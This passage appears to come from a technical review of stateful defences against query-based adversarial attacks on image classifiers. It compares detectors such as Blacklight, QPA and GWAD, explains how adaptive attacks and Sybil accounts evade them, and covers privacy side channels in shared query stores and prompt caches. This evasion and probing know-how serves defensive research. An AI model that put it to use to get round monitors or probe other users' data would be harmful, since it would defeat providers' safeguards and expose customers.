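DPAttack has since evaded Blacklight with far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on ImageNet, each in an ordinary and an adapted form, with a limit of 100 queries per image. Blacklight detected the ordinary forms on about 77% of images, and they succeeded on 22% and 24.5%. It never detected the adapted forms, which succeeded on 41% and 43%. Blacklight was the only stateful detector in the test, so these results are weak evidence about detectors that work differently.

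### Judging queries as a group

Blacklight and PIHA flag a query if it is close enough to a single earlier one, so an attacker can evade them by keeping the similarity between every pair of queries just below the threshold. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding up the weaker similarities across a whole series of queries. Its detector, QPA, builds a graph of queries, linking each new one to the most similar earlier one and weighting the link by the share of fingerprint hashes they have in common. For colour images, it uses PIHA's fingerprints. QPA adds no link if the best match falls below a minimum set from a sample of harmless queries.

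Linked queries form groups, and a group's anomaly score is the sum of its link weights. If an attacker keeps every link at 0.2, well below Blacklight's threshold of 0.5, the group's score is about 20 after 100 queries. Three holiday photographs of the same beach, joined by two links of 0.4, score only 0.8. Averaging the weights instead would make the photographs look more suspicious than the attack, with a score of 0.4 compared with 0.2.

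QPA then applies Grubbs's test, a statistical test for outliers, to find groups with unusually high scores. A small neural network examines the shape of any of these groups with more than 15 queries. Attack queries tend to fan out around one image, move on to a slightly altered image and fan out again, whereas harmless queries link up more haphazardly. Removing the network raised the average false positive rate from zero to 5.29% in a test with HopSkipJump.

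Li, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on four datasets, with attack queries making up 1% of the total. They then repeated the attacks using Feng and colleagues' adaptive method.

| Average result | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack queries detected | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries before first detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
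| Success of adaptive attacks | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

Some of these comparisons overstate QPA's advantage. Most of Blacklight's 0.77% comes from a single result of 13%, for the Boundary Attack on MNIST, and its rate on ImageNet was at most 0.14%. Blacklight also detected only 3% of Boundary Attack queries on ImageNet in this test, compared with 95% in its designers' test. The attack was untargeted in one test and targeted in the other, which may explain part of the difference.

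Another weakness of the adaptive result is that Feng and colleagues' method learns to avoid a close match with a single earlier query, whereas QPA judges whole groups of queries. The 4.08% therefore measures QPA's performance against an attack designed for older detectors. An attacker who tried to keep groups small or make their shape look harmless might do better.

QPA can also miss short attacks, because its network examines queries as a group and ten are too few. Its highest failure rates were 20% for Square Attack and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10, where some attacks finished within ten queries. Short attacks have become more common since then. DPAttack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 37% of ImageNet photographs within ten queries.

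The daily reset has the same problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker who stopped at each detection and resumed after the next reset would need 333 days, based on an average attack of 6,721 queries and about 20 undetected queries a day. By the same calculation, a 39-query attack would take two days.

With QPA, the provider records which queries resemble each other as well as their fingerprints. It keeps harmless-looking groups of queries on disk until the next reset, so the record covers honest customers too.

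### Telling a camera from an attacker

Video frames are a hard test of a detector's false positive rate, because consecutive frames are often near-copies. Li, Zhang and colleagues treated each frame of 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos of faces as a query, and repeated this ten times. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of frames, PIHA 23.66% and QPA 0.23%. Blacklight's designers had measured 1.74% on frames from celebrity videos, or roughly 7% counting exact duplicates. The gap suggests that the false positive rate on video depends heavily on which frames the testers choose.

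Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's own scores to distinguish attack queries from ordinary camera frames. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores should drift as the attack progresses. They expect the scores of ordinary frames to vary without this trend.

Their detector first looks for similar queries using salted randomised quantisation. This resembles Blacklight's salted bands, but the bands are wider (80 steps instead of 50), so they catch queries that are further apart. The detector also sometimes moves a value up a band at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how large a change is needed to escape detection. The detector then compares randomly chosen windows of the image with those from earlier queries.

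Once at least 15 similar queries have accumulated, the detector takes the class predicted for the first one and lists the score that each query in the group received for that class. It applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether scores are correlated with those that came shortly before. The standard formula is

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ r_k² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h,

where n is the number of scores, r_k is the correlation between scores k places apart, and h is the longest gap considered. A large Q means that the order of the scores is unlikely to be random. The detector flags the group if a random order would produce so large a value less than 2.5% of the time.

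Lee and colleagues ran five attacks and used 20 attack sequences for each, taking only the first 50 queries of every sequence. They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. They also tested a version of Blacklight that they had tuned for accuracy on this kind of data. The averages were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: detection | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: detection | ImageNet: false positives |
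|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Tuning Blacklight to avoid false positives on camera stills made it miss almost half of the attack queries on ImageNet. The new detector avoided most of that loss in detection, although its false positive rate reached 0.09 in the Boundary Attack test.

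It is unclear what these rates measure, because Lee and colleagues define them in two ways. They give the usual definition of the false positive rate, the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, but also define it as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. Under the second definition, the detection and false positive rates would have to add up to 1, and they don't. Under the first, a false positive rate of 0.42 means that about 2,940 harmless queries were flagged. Even if these included all 2,000 camera stills, Blacklight must also have flagged about 19% of the ordinary photographs, compared with 0.37% in its designers' test. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the detectors with each other than for predicting how many false alarms a real service would get.

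The main test also shuffled the camera stills, which would remove any drift in their scores. A second test kept the stills in order, and the new detector flagged none of 100 sequences of 50 frames on either dataset. Default Blacklight flagged all 100 on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet. This is better evidence that the Ljung–Box test helps, but the footage was limited, and gradual changes such as dusk falling over a car park or a person walking slowly towards a camera could make a classifier's scores drift much as an attack does.

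The test against adaptive attackers was weaker still. It used 20 images per dataset and only the first stage of the detector, so it did not include attacks that disguise the drift in scores. Neither of the two adaptive attacks succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks also failed every time against default Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The attacks in this test were evidently much less effective than the originals, so their failure is weak evidence that the new detector can withstand adaptive attackers.

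The detector can also be too slow. It took up to about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to about 45 on ImageNet, where DPAttack uses a median of 39.

### Other recent detectors and an independent test

*Mind the Gap* introduced GWAD, a detector that examines the change from each query to the next. Suppose an attacker tests x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the three random changes all have length r. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so the steps between queries, u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, have a dot product of about −r² and lengths of about √2 × r. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about −r²/(2r²) = −0.5. HopSkipJump produces many cosines at this value, while NES, which tests changes in opposite pairs, produces many at −0.71. Cosines for harmless queries are much more spread out.

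GWAD sorts the latest 256 cosines into a histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram as an attack or not. In tests with six attacks, it detected at least 99.4% of the attack sequences. It could also intrude less on customers' privacy than a query store, since computing the next cosine requires only the last two queries. But the pattern disappears if other customers' queries are mixed in with the attacker's. The provider would presumably have to track each account separately, which an attacker can exploit by using Sybil accounts. Many current attacks also need fewer than 256 queries.

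*AdvQDet* (2024) returned to comparing embeddings, using an image encoder trained to give an image and its adversarially altered copies similar embeddings. It typically detects an attack by the third query. It responds to a suspicious query by repeating the answer it gave to the most similar earlier query, rather than refusing to answer. An honest customer whose image matches by accident could therefore receive the label of someone else's image.

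*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, the three detectors that had seemed to resist adaptive attacks. GWAD and QPA were vulnerable to attacks with a perturbation budget in the ℓ∞ norm, whereas QPA's original tests had mostly used attacks based on Euclidean distance. AdvQDet held up better, but a new attack designed to avoid detection defeated it on 39% of images with a budget of 0.05, 54% with 0.07 and 75.5% with 0.09.

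Those percentages count an image as lost if any of 22 attempts succeeded, each starting from different random numbers. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only 2.2% would produce the 39%. A detector can therefore look almost perfect in a single run and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying, particularly if the provider regularly clears the store. Randomly cropping and resizing images before classification reduced attack success by up to 26.5%.

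### What a convincing adaptive test would include

Ali and colleagues propose that every evaluation should measure false positives, include attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, allow repeated attempts, try several realistic perturbation budgets and use an attack designed for the specific detector. Each new detector therefore needs a new attack to test it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) found that defences which control a system's responses are an essential complement to making the model more robust, but that adaptive attackers can get around them, so the defences must adapt too.

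Tests should use an attacker who knows how the detector works, faces the complete detector and responds to everything it does. Testers who reuse an existing attack should first check that it matches its published results against older detectors. This check would have exposed the problem in the test by Lee and colleagues. Tests should also include attacks that finish in 10 or 20 queries, because detectors that wait for a group of queries to form are weakest against them.

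Testers should choose the harmless queries as carefully as the attacks. These queries should include frames from fixed cameras, bursts of nearly identical photographs and exact duplicates, all in their original order, and the store of past queries should be as full as it would be on a real service. Testers should report the false-positive rate separately for each kind of image, because the overall rate depends on how many camera frames the test includes.

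The number of attacks matters too. If none of 20 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 100 attacks and no successes, that limit falls to about 3%.

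## What can a stored history of queries reveal about the people who sent them?

When all accounts share one query store, the service may refuse a customer's picture because a stranger has already sent a similar one. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that any customer can use these refusals to find out what other people have sent, without access to the provider's computers. They call such a leak a side channel because part of the system gives away information as a by-product of doing another job.

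### How a refusal gives away an earlier query

Debenedetti and colleagues attacked Blacklight, which refuses a query if its fingerprint shares more than half of its hashes with that of an earlier query. Someone can use membership inference on the query store to find out whether anyone has sent the service a particular picture. They send the picture themselves and see whether the service refuses it. A refusal means that somebody has very probably sent it since the provider last cleared the store, while a classification means that nobody has.

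The test of the attack first sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to stand in for customers' queries, then probed with those images and 1,000 new ones. Blacklight refused all of the images that had been sent before and none of the new ones, so the attack had a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%.

The true positive rate had to be perfect for exact copies, because Blacklight always computes the same fingerprint from the same image. The false positive rate would probably be higher on a real service with more stored queries, perhaps closer to the 0.37% that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet. At that rate, the strength of a refusal as evidence depends on how likely it already was that a customer had sent the picture. If customers have sent only one in 1,000 of the pictures that the prober tries, about four in five refusals would be false alarms. But if the prober already thinks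 there is a 50% chance that someone has sent a particular picture, a refusal raises that to 99.6%.

The main limit on the attack is that the prober must already have the picture or a near-copy of it. Probing can't reveal a medical scan that the prober has never seen, and a photograph of the same person from another angle would almost certainly not match. The prober also can't tell from a refusal who sent the picture, but could get around this by making a unique picture, giving it to one person and later checking whether it has reached the service.

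Two people could also pass secret messages this way, one by sending or not sending an agreed picture and the other by probing for it. *Privacy Aware Data Deduplication for Side Channel in Cloud Storage* (Yu, Gochhayat and colleagues, 2018) describes such a covert channel in storage services that skip an upload if another customer has already stored the same file. It also describes an attacker who uploads many versions of a colleague's pay slip, each with a different salary, to see which one the service already has. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) makes a similar point about language models. If requests to a service follow a known template, an attacker can check with a single request whether someone has asked about a particular account number.

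Blacklight is harder to exploit in this way because it matches pictures loosely. Two pay slips that differ in a few digits would share most of their hashes, so a refusal would show that someone had sent such a pay slip but not what the salary was. The first probe also goes into the store, so every later version would match the prober's own query, and the prober gets only one useful answer per picture until the provider next clears the store.

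### Separate stores or a shared one

Giving each account its own store removes the leak, because the detector then compares each query only with others from the same account. But it also lets an attacker escape detection with Sybil accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues see a strong tension between security and privacy in this choice, and they found the same problem in other systems. Detectors for model extraction kept a separate history for each account at the time, which left them open to Sybil accounts, and merging the histories would have created a similar leak. Some services record everything a language model writes to recognise machine-written text later, and anyone can use them to check whether the model wrote a given passage for somebody else.

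Language-model companies have faced a similar choice over prompt caches. A prompt cache stores the computation for a piece of text, so a later request with the same beginning gets a faster response. In Addagada's measurements, the first piece of the answer arrived after 32.8 milliseconds with the cache and 149.6 without it. If all customers share the cache, a customer who gets a fast response can tell that someone recently sent the same text.

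In late 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* and found that seven shared a cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results. Fahey (2026) writes in *CacheProbe* that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation. This separation has a fairly small drawback because, unlike splitting a detector's store, it only makes some responses slower.

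Keeping a separate store for each account protects people only if each person has their own account. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that some relay services pass on many people's requests under one identity. A store kept for that identity would mix these people's queries, and any of them could probe it for the others' queries.

A provider that keeps a shared store could try to make matches harder to notice by repeating an earlier answer instead of refusing, as *AdvQDet* does. This probably hides matches fairly well if the service returns only hard labels, but soft labels could still reveal them. In a separate attack on training data, Debenedetti and colleagues made altered copies of an image that all resembled the original but not each other. If each copy's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, two copies can have a similarity of only 0.9² = 0.81.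 A prober could send two such copies. They would normally get slightly different scores, so identical scores would suggest that both had matched the same earlier query.

*Mirage* (2026) instead tries to recognise the probers. It protects semantic caches, which reuse an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough to the earlier one. These caches therefore match queries much as *AdvQDet* does. The defence looks for a burst of near-identical questions that try one possible answer after another. It cut the success of a membership attack from 99.2% to 46.8%, about what guessing would achieve. But a prober who wants to check one picture needs only one query, and that would not look like a burst.

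### What the provider keeps, and who could read it

Other customers can learn about a shared store only from how the service responds. The operator, meaning the provider and any staff with access to the detector, can learn more, and so can a thief who copies the store. How much they learn depends on what the detector records.

| What the store holds | Example | What a thief could learn from the store alone | What the operator could learn |
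|---|---|---|---|
| Images | GWAD (latest two queries) | what the pictures show | the same |
| Embeddings | Chen and colleagues, *AdvQDet* | which pictures look alike | whether a guessed picture is there |
| Salted hashes | Blacklight | which queries are near-copies | whether a guessed picture is there |
| Scores | Lee and colleagues | what the classifier took each picture to show | the same |
| Counts of borderline queries | boundary detection | how many each account sent | the same |

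Someone who steals the encoder along with the embeddings can test guesses just as the operator can. Scores can be sensitive even without the picture. If a skin-cancer classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.93 for melanoma, that score may matter more to the sender than the image. Boundary detection, an older method described by Lee and colleagues, reveals the least. It flags accounts that send many queries close to the border between two classes, so in principle it needs only a running count for each account. But counting by account again leaves it open to Sybil accounts.

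Salted hashes are hard to reverse, but the operator, or anyone else who holds the salts, can check a candidate picture against Blacklight's store without reversing them. They put the picture through Blacklight's ordinary procedure and look up the resulting hashes in the store, as the detector does with each new query. A match shows that the store contains a near-copy. Li and colleagues measured 4 to 8 milliseconds for each CIFAR-10 image, and at that speed the operator could test a million candidates in one to two hours.

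A thief who obtains the salts can do the same. The detector needs them for every query, so the provider can't keep them offline. Even without the salts, a thief could send candidate pictures from an ordinary account before stealing the store. If the thief can recognise the resulting entries, any other fingerprint that matches one of them shows that someone else sent nearly the same picture.

For small images, the operator might recover some content without guessing the whole picture. Each hash for a CIFAR-10 image covers 20 values, each placed in one of six bands, which allows 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, combinations. A machine that computed a billion hashes a second could try them all in about six weeks. The search would reveal rough brightness levels for at most 1,000 of the image's 3,072 values, because the fingerprint keeps only 50 hashes. For ImageNet photographs, Li and colleagues used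 windows of 50 values, which have far too many combinations to search this way.

### Measuring the leak with differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a way to measure the leak and set a limit on it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the standard definition:

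Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here S and S′ are two versions of the query store that differ by a single query, M(S) is the response to a new query when the service holds S, and O is any set of possible responses. The inequality must also hold with S and S′ swapped, so adding or removing one query can make a response in O at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.5 that factor is about 1.65, and with ε = 0 the query makes no difference beyond δ.

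The calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own unless a source is named, and they use δ = 0. Suppose that the prober sends a near-copy of some customer's query. Let TPR be the chance of a refusal if the store contains the customer's query, and FPR the chance if it doesn't. The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, an inequality that *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) gives for any test that tries to tell two such datasets apart. Rearranging it gives

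ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR).

If a single earlier near-copy makes the detector refuse a query with 99% probability, and the detector mistakenly refuses 1% of other queries, then a refusal is 99 times as likely when the customer sent the picture. ε must therefore be at least ln(99) ≈ 4.6. A more accurate detector of this kind reveals more to the prober, because a refusal is stronger evidence of a match. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1%, for example, raises the minimum ε to 6.9.

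Blacklight does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. If the store contains an exact copy of the queried picture, the chance that Blacklight answers is zero, and without the copy it is well above zero. Differential privacy requires the second probability to be at most e^ε times the first, which is impossible when the first is zero.

A detector can have a smaller ε if it waits for several near-copies. Each one can multiply the chance of a refusal by at most e^ε, so k of them can multiply it by at most e^(kε). The detector therefore needs at least

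k ≥ ln(TPR / FPR) / ε

earlier near-copies before it can reach the desired detection rate. The table gives the minimum number for a 99% chance of refusal.

| ε | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 69 |

Sun and Xiao proved a similar limit for shared prompt caches. If k other accounts have sent some text, the most a customer can gain from its being cached is roughly proportional to k times the leakage the provider allows.

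A detector that waits for 10 near-copies before acting will miss short attacks, including many of DPAttack's. Waiting also isn't enough to protect privacy. Suppose a detector examines queries in groups, as QPA by Li, Zhang and colleagues does, and refuses them once a group reaches a fixed, known size. A prober can then bring a group to just below that size and check whether a customer's query has brought it to the limit.

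### A random threshold

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the provider could choose a random threshold for the number of similar past queries, but they leave the idea to future work. According to Yu and colleagues, a 2010 cloud-storage design had already used a similar idea. Each piece of data had a secret threshold, chosen with equal probability from 1 to some maximum, and the service skipped an upload only after it had received that many copies. Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2016) proved in *Side channels in deduplication* that such schemes must trade security against efficiency. Yu and colleagues credit them with showing that equal probabilities are the best choice by a natural measure of privacy.

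Such a threshold makes the leak rarer, but a positive response still proves that someone has stored the file. The same would be true of a detector. If its threshold were drawn at random from 1 to 30, a picture with one earlier match would have a 1 in 30 chance of refusal, while a picture with none would never be refused, ignoring accidental matches. A prober who tried 1,000 pictures that customers had each sent once would get about 33 refusals, each proving that a customer had sent that picture.

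Laplace noise avoids giving certain proof. This is a random number that is usually close to zero but can occasionally be large. With scale b, the chance that it is at least x is ½ × e^(−x/b), for x of zero or more. The detector counts the earlier near-copies, adds fresh noise to the count, and refuses the query if the total is at least 30. One extra query changes the count by at most one, which gives ε = 1/b for each response. With a scale of 2, ε is 0.5, and the chances of refusal are:

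| Earlier near-copies | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 1 | 2.5 in 10 million |
| 10 | 2.3 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 29 | 30% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 38 | 99% |

With the noise added, a prober who sends one copy of a picture learns almost nothing about whether someone has sent it before. Refusals are very rare either way, and an earlier match makes one only 1.65 times as likely. The noise would also cause few wrongful refusals, about 46 a day on a service with 300 million daily queries and no near-copies among them.

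### What the random threshold costs

The first drawback is later detection. If every query in an attack is a near-copy of all the others, the attacker has about a 94% chance of getting 25 answers before the first refusal. The chance of any refusal within the first ten queries is about 1 in 29,000, so an attack that short would almost always escape. A lower threshold would detect attacks sooner but wrongly refuse more queries. With a threshold of 8, the chance of refusal reaches 99% after 16 near-copies, but the detector also refuses about 0.9% of queries that match nothing.

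A noisy threshold of 30 with daily resets would also help patient attackers. They could get about 30 answers a day, so the HopSkipJump attack that needed about three years against Blacklight could finish in a little over five weeks.

Probers can also raise the count themselves. After sending a picture 29 times, a prober has a 30% chance of refusal on the next copy if nobody else has sent it, and a 50% chance if one customer has. A single answer is weak evidence, but about 130 independent answers would let the prober tell the two cases apart with 99% accuracy. The prober can't get these by sending more copies of the same picture, because the count soon goes well past the threshold and every copy is refused in either case. The prober would need about 130 altered versions that all match the customer's picture but not each other, and would have to send each one 30 times. At the price of $1.50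 per thousand queries quoted earlier, the 3,900 queries would cost about $6.

Debenedetti and colleagues made 256 such versions of one image to attack a system that removes duplicates from training data, so the method may be practical against detectors that compare embeddings. It might be harder against Blacklight's salted hashes. The provider could at least reuse the same noise for identical pictures. The prober would then learn only the point at which refusals begin, and sending more copies of the same picture would not push ε above 0.5, although altered versions would still get fresh noise.

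To keep its guarantee, the provider has to limit the total ε of all these responses, and this limit is called the privacy budget. If each response has ε = 0.5, ten responses that depend on the same customer's query could together have an ε of up to 5. The sparse vector technique makes the budget last longer. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes its basic procedure, which adds noise to the threshold once and fresh noise to every count, and stops at the first count that comes out above the threshold. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) explains that only answers above the threshold use up budget. For a detector, this would mean that each refusal uses some of the budget and honest queries with few matches use none.

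The technique needs more noise, however. In a standard version with ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 4 for the threshold and 8 for each count. With a threshold of 30, the detector would then refuse about 1.6% of queries that match nothing. Bringing this down to one in a million would take a threshold of about 107, which is more queries than many current attacks need. (Versions designed specifically for counts can use less noise.)

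An attacker could also trigger refusals to use up the budget. The provider would then have to stop refusing queries, clear the store early or accept a weaker guarantee, and the first two would help the attacker.

*Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes a related problem in a system that privately checks whether enough records match a query. A user can push the count over the threshold by sending duplicates, which the paper concludes would be very hard to prevent entirely without authenticating users. A detector could count accounts instead of queries, but its protection would again depend on how hard it is to open many accounts.

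One person can also block a picture for everyone else by inflating its count. With Blacklight, sending the picture makes the service refuse it from others until the next reset. A noisy threshold of 30 makes blocking harder, because it takes about 38 copies to make refusal 99% likely.

The guarantee also covers only one query at a time. Someone who sends a burst of ten nearly identical photographs adds ten to the count, which raises the effective ε for the burst from 0.5 to 5. A refusal can then become up to 148 times as likely. A fixed camera could add hundreds of near-copies in a day, and a prober who had one of its frames could confirm with a single query that the camera's pictures had gone through the service.

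## Can attacks be limited when the provider cannot read or link the queries?

Every detector described so far has to read customers' queries, or at least compute something from them. A hospital that sends scans may not want the provider to do either. Encrypted inference (also called private inference) lets a provider classify a picture without seeing it, but it also hides the near-identical queries that can reveal an attack.

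### What encryption hides, and what it doesn't stop

Most of these systems use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If the provider adds an encrypted 2 to an encrypted 3, it gets an encrypted 5 without learning any of the three numbers. The customer encrypts a picture with their own key, the provider runs the classifier on the encrypted values, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. Encrypting the same picture twice gives two results that look unrelated, so the provider can't recognise even an exact duplicate. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) points out that a server working on encrypted values cannot inspect or compare them, which rules out the usual ways of monitoring queries.

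Encrypting the queries does not reduce what an attacker learns, because they can decrypt the answers to their own queries. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives a simple example in which five encrypted queries copy a linear model with four inputs. A query of all zeros returns the model's constant, and setting one input at a time to 1 returns each coefficient plus that constant. *Gecko* (2026), a private-inference system, is designed only to avoid making copying easier, on the assumption that customers can copy any prediction service through ordinary queries.

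Searches for adversarial examples work too. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) attacked small classifiers of the kind that run under homomorphic encryption. Its attack altered broad patches of light and dark before fine detail, and succeeded on 94% of CIFAR-10 images, averaging about 100 queries for untargeted attacks and 200 for targeted ones. The changes were fairly large, however, with an average Euclidean length of 3.6 in the untargeted test. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each value would allow at most about 1.7, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both cases.

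Xue and colleagues' defence adds random noise to the encrypted scores, which the provider can do without reading anything. Targeted attacks then failed 91.9% of the time and untargeted ones 63.4%, while the classifier got 74.6% of ordinary images right. But the attackers had only about 300 queries per image for targeted attacks and 200 for untargeted ones. When attackers sent each image three times and averaged the answers, the targeted failure rate fell to 83.5%, even within the same query limit.

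This defence frustrates attacks without detecting them. A literature search up to early December 2026 turned up no published system that combines encrypted inference with a detector for attack queries. The nearest candidates each solve part of the problem:

| Approach | What it hides from the provider | Built to stop attack queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted similarity tests | the pictures | no, built for storage and for finding known harmful images |
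| Detector in trusted hardware | the pictures and the query store | yes, but against model copying |
| Anonymous tokens | who sent each query | no, built for rate limits in general |
| Calibrated proof of work | nothing, but the provider can avoid storing queries | yes, but against model copying |

### Comparing pictures that stay encrypted

In principle, a provider can compute the distance between two encrypted pictures, but the result is also encrypted. If only the customer has the key, an attacking customer learns that the detector found a match, but the provider doesn't. The provider could still withhold the real answer by multiplying the encrypted answer by an encrypted value that is 0 if there is a match and 1 if there isn't, so that the attacker decrypts a useless answer.

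The keys are a harder problem because ordinary homomorphic encryption can only combine values encrypted under the same key. If each customer has their own key, the detector can compare queries only within one account. An attacker who spread queries across Sybil accounts would defeat it, as they would any detector that stores each account's queries separately.

Several parties can instead share one key that is split so that no party can decrypt anything alone. Kanpak and colleagues use such a key for a text or image classifier that several organisations train together. The customer runs a public part of the network on their own computer and encrypts the result. The server applies the last layer and picks the highest-scoring class while the data stays encrypted. A group of the organisations then jointly converts the encrypted label so that only the customer can decrypt it.

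One query takes 443 seconds on a single processor core with four classes, and 1,713 seconds with 100. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that using a graphics processor for the slowest step would reduce this to between 56 and 255 seconds. Returning the scores would take 2.6 seconds with four classes, so almost all the time is spent finding the largest encrypted score. That step protects the model from copying but does not improve the sender's privacy.

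A similarity detector would need many such comparisons. Each takes about 16 seconds if the organisations help the server with part of the work, or about 200 seconds if the server works alone. An encrypted value can hold 16,384 numbers, so checking a query against a million stored ones would take at least 62 comparisons. That comes to about 17 minutes with help or three and a half hours without, before counting the time to compute the distances. These are rough estimates from a system built for another purpose, and a purpose-built design could be much faster. But Blacklight does the whole check on unencrypted CIFAR-10 images in milliseconds, so the encrypted check would have to be thousands of times faster to match it.

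More efficient methods of private matching exist for other purposes. *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (2021) describes a protocol by Kulshrestha and Mayer that sorts a list of perceptual hashes into buckets. The customer's device and the server then privately test whether a picture's hash is within a few bits of any hash in one bucket. Apple proposed a different protocol to find known child-abuse images among photos in cloud storage. It used private set intersection, which finds the items two lists have in common without revealing the rest. According to the 2021 paper, private computation between two parties was not yet efficient enough for this job.

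These protocols compare a picture with a fixed list that the provider is allowed to know, but an attack detector has to compare the picture with other customers' recent queries, which the provider is also not supposed to read.

*Secure Single-Server Nearly-Identical Image Deduplication* (2020) describes an earlier storage system that comes closer, because it matches pictures across users. One server holds only perceptual hashes and another holds only encrypted pictures. But the system finds duplicates only among users who share a key, so an attacker could spread queries over several groups.

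If the customer's device computes the fingerprint, an attacker can send an encrypted picture of a cat with the fingerprint of a different picture. To prevent this, the provider would need a cryptographic proof that the fingerprint was computed from the encrypted picture, which adds computation to every query, including those from honest customers.

### A detector inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area, often called an enclave, that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can also produce a signed statement identifying the program running there, which is called attestation. A detector in an enclave can work on unencrypted pictures at nearly normal speed, because the hardware protects them.

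In *MLCapsule*, Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) built such a system on the customer's own computer. The provider sends an encrypted classifier that only the enclave can decrypt, and the customer's pictures never leave the machine. The enclave also runs PRADA, the detector for model copying mentioned earlier. With 3,000 earlier queries stored, the check took 38 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 10 milliseconds outside the enclave. It took 2.2 seconds for a 215×215 picture of a traffic sign. Classification itself took about twice as long as without the enclave.

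This is a working combination of private inference and attack detection, but Hanzlik and colleagues did not test it on searches for adversarial examples. PRADA would probably be poor at detecting these, since it was slow to flag accounts in Li and colleagues' tests. The store also covers only one machine. Hanzlik and colleagues argue that setting up a new enclave takes some effort and that each one is tied to a particular person, so the provider could expel attackers. The defence then again depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get a new identity.

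The customer also controls the computer that runs the enclave. Between sessions, the enclave saves its store as an encrypted file on the customer's disk. An attacker who can't read the file can still replace it with an older copy, erasing everything the detector has recorded since. Hardware counters can prevent this. More seriously, other researchers had just broken the Intel technology that the prototype used, and Hanzlik and colleagues advised against using that generation in practice.

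An enclave on the provider's side could keep one store for all accounts. Customers' devices would check the attestation before sending a picture, and the attested program could delete the store every day. The operator could no longer look up a guessed picture directly, but anyone could still probe the store through refusals, as described in the previous section.

Deletion would need the same protection against restored copies. Keeping the store only in working memory would avoid saved copies, but every restart would then erase it and let a patient attacker start over.

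Memory should no longer be an obstacle. The 2018 prototype had 90 MB of protected memory, enough for about 56,000 Blacklight fingerprints. Newer processors and graphics cards can run whole language models in protected memory, so a million fingerprints would fit easily. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested this newer hardware and concluded that trusted hardware is currently the only practical way to protect queries to these models.

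The literature search found no test of this kind of shared detector, which some privacy promises would forbid. Apple promises that *Private Cloud Compute*, which processes requests from Apple devices on protected servers, will use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. Keeping one customer's picture to judge another customer's query would break that promise, even if no person saw the picture.

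### Counting queries without knowing who sent them

A provider can also limit attacks by capping the number of queries per person. An ordinary cap requires an account, which links all of a person's queries to each other and usually to a name. Privacy Pass, an internet standard, replaces the account with single-use tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes an attester that checks that the customer is entitled to tokens, an issuer that signs them, and a service that accepts them. One company may fill more than one of these roles.

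1. **Issue.** The customer's device picks a long random number, which will become the token, and disguises it by combining it with a second random number. This step is called blinding. The issuer signs the disguised number, up to the customer's limit.
2. **Unblinding.** The device removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on the original number, which the issuer has never seen.
3. **Redemption.** The device sends the number and signature along with a query. The service checks the signature, checks that nobody has used the number before, and answers.

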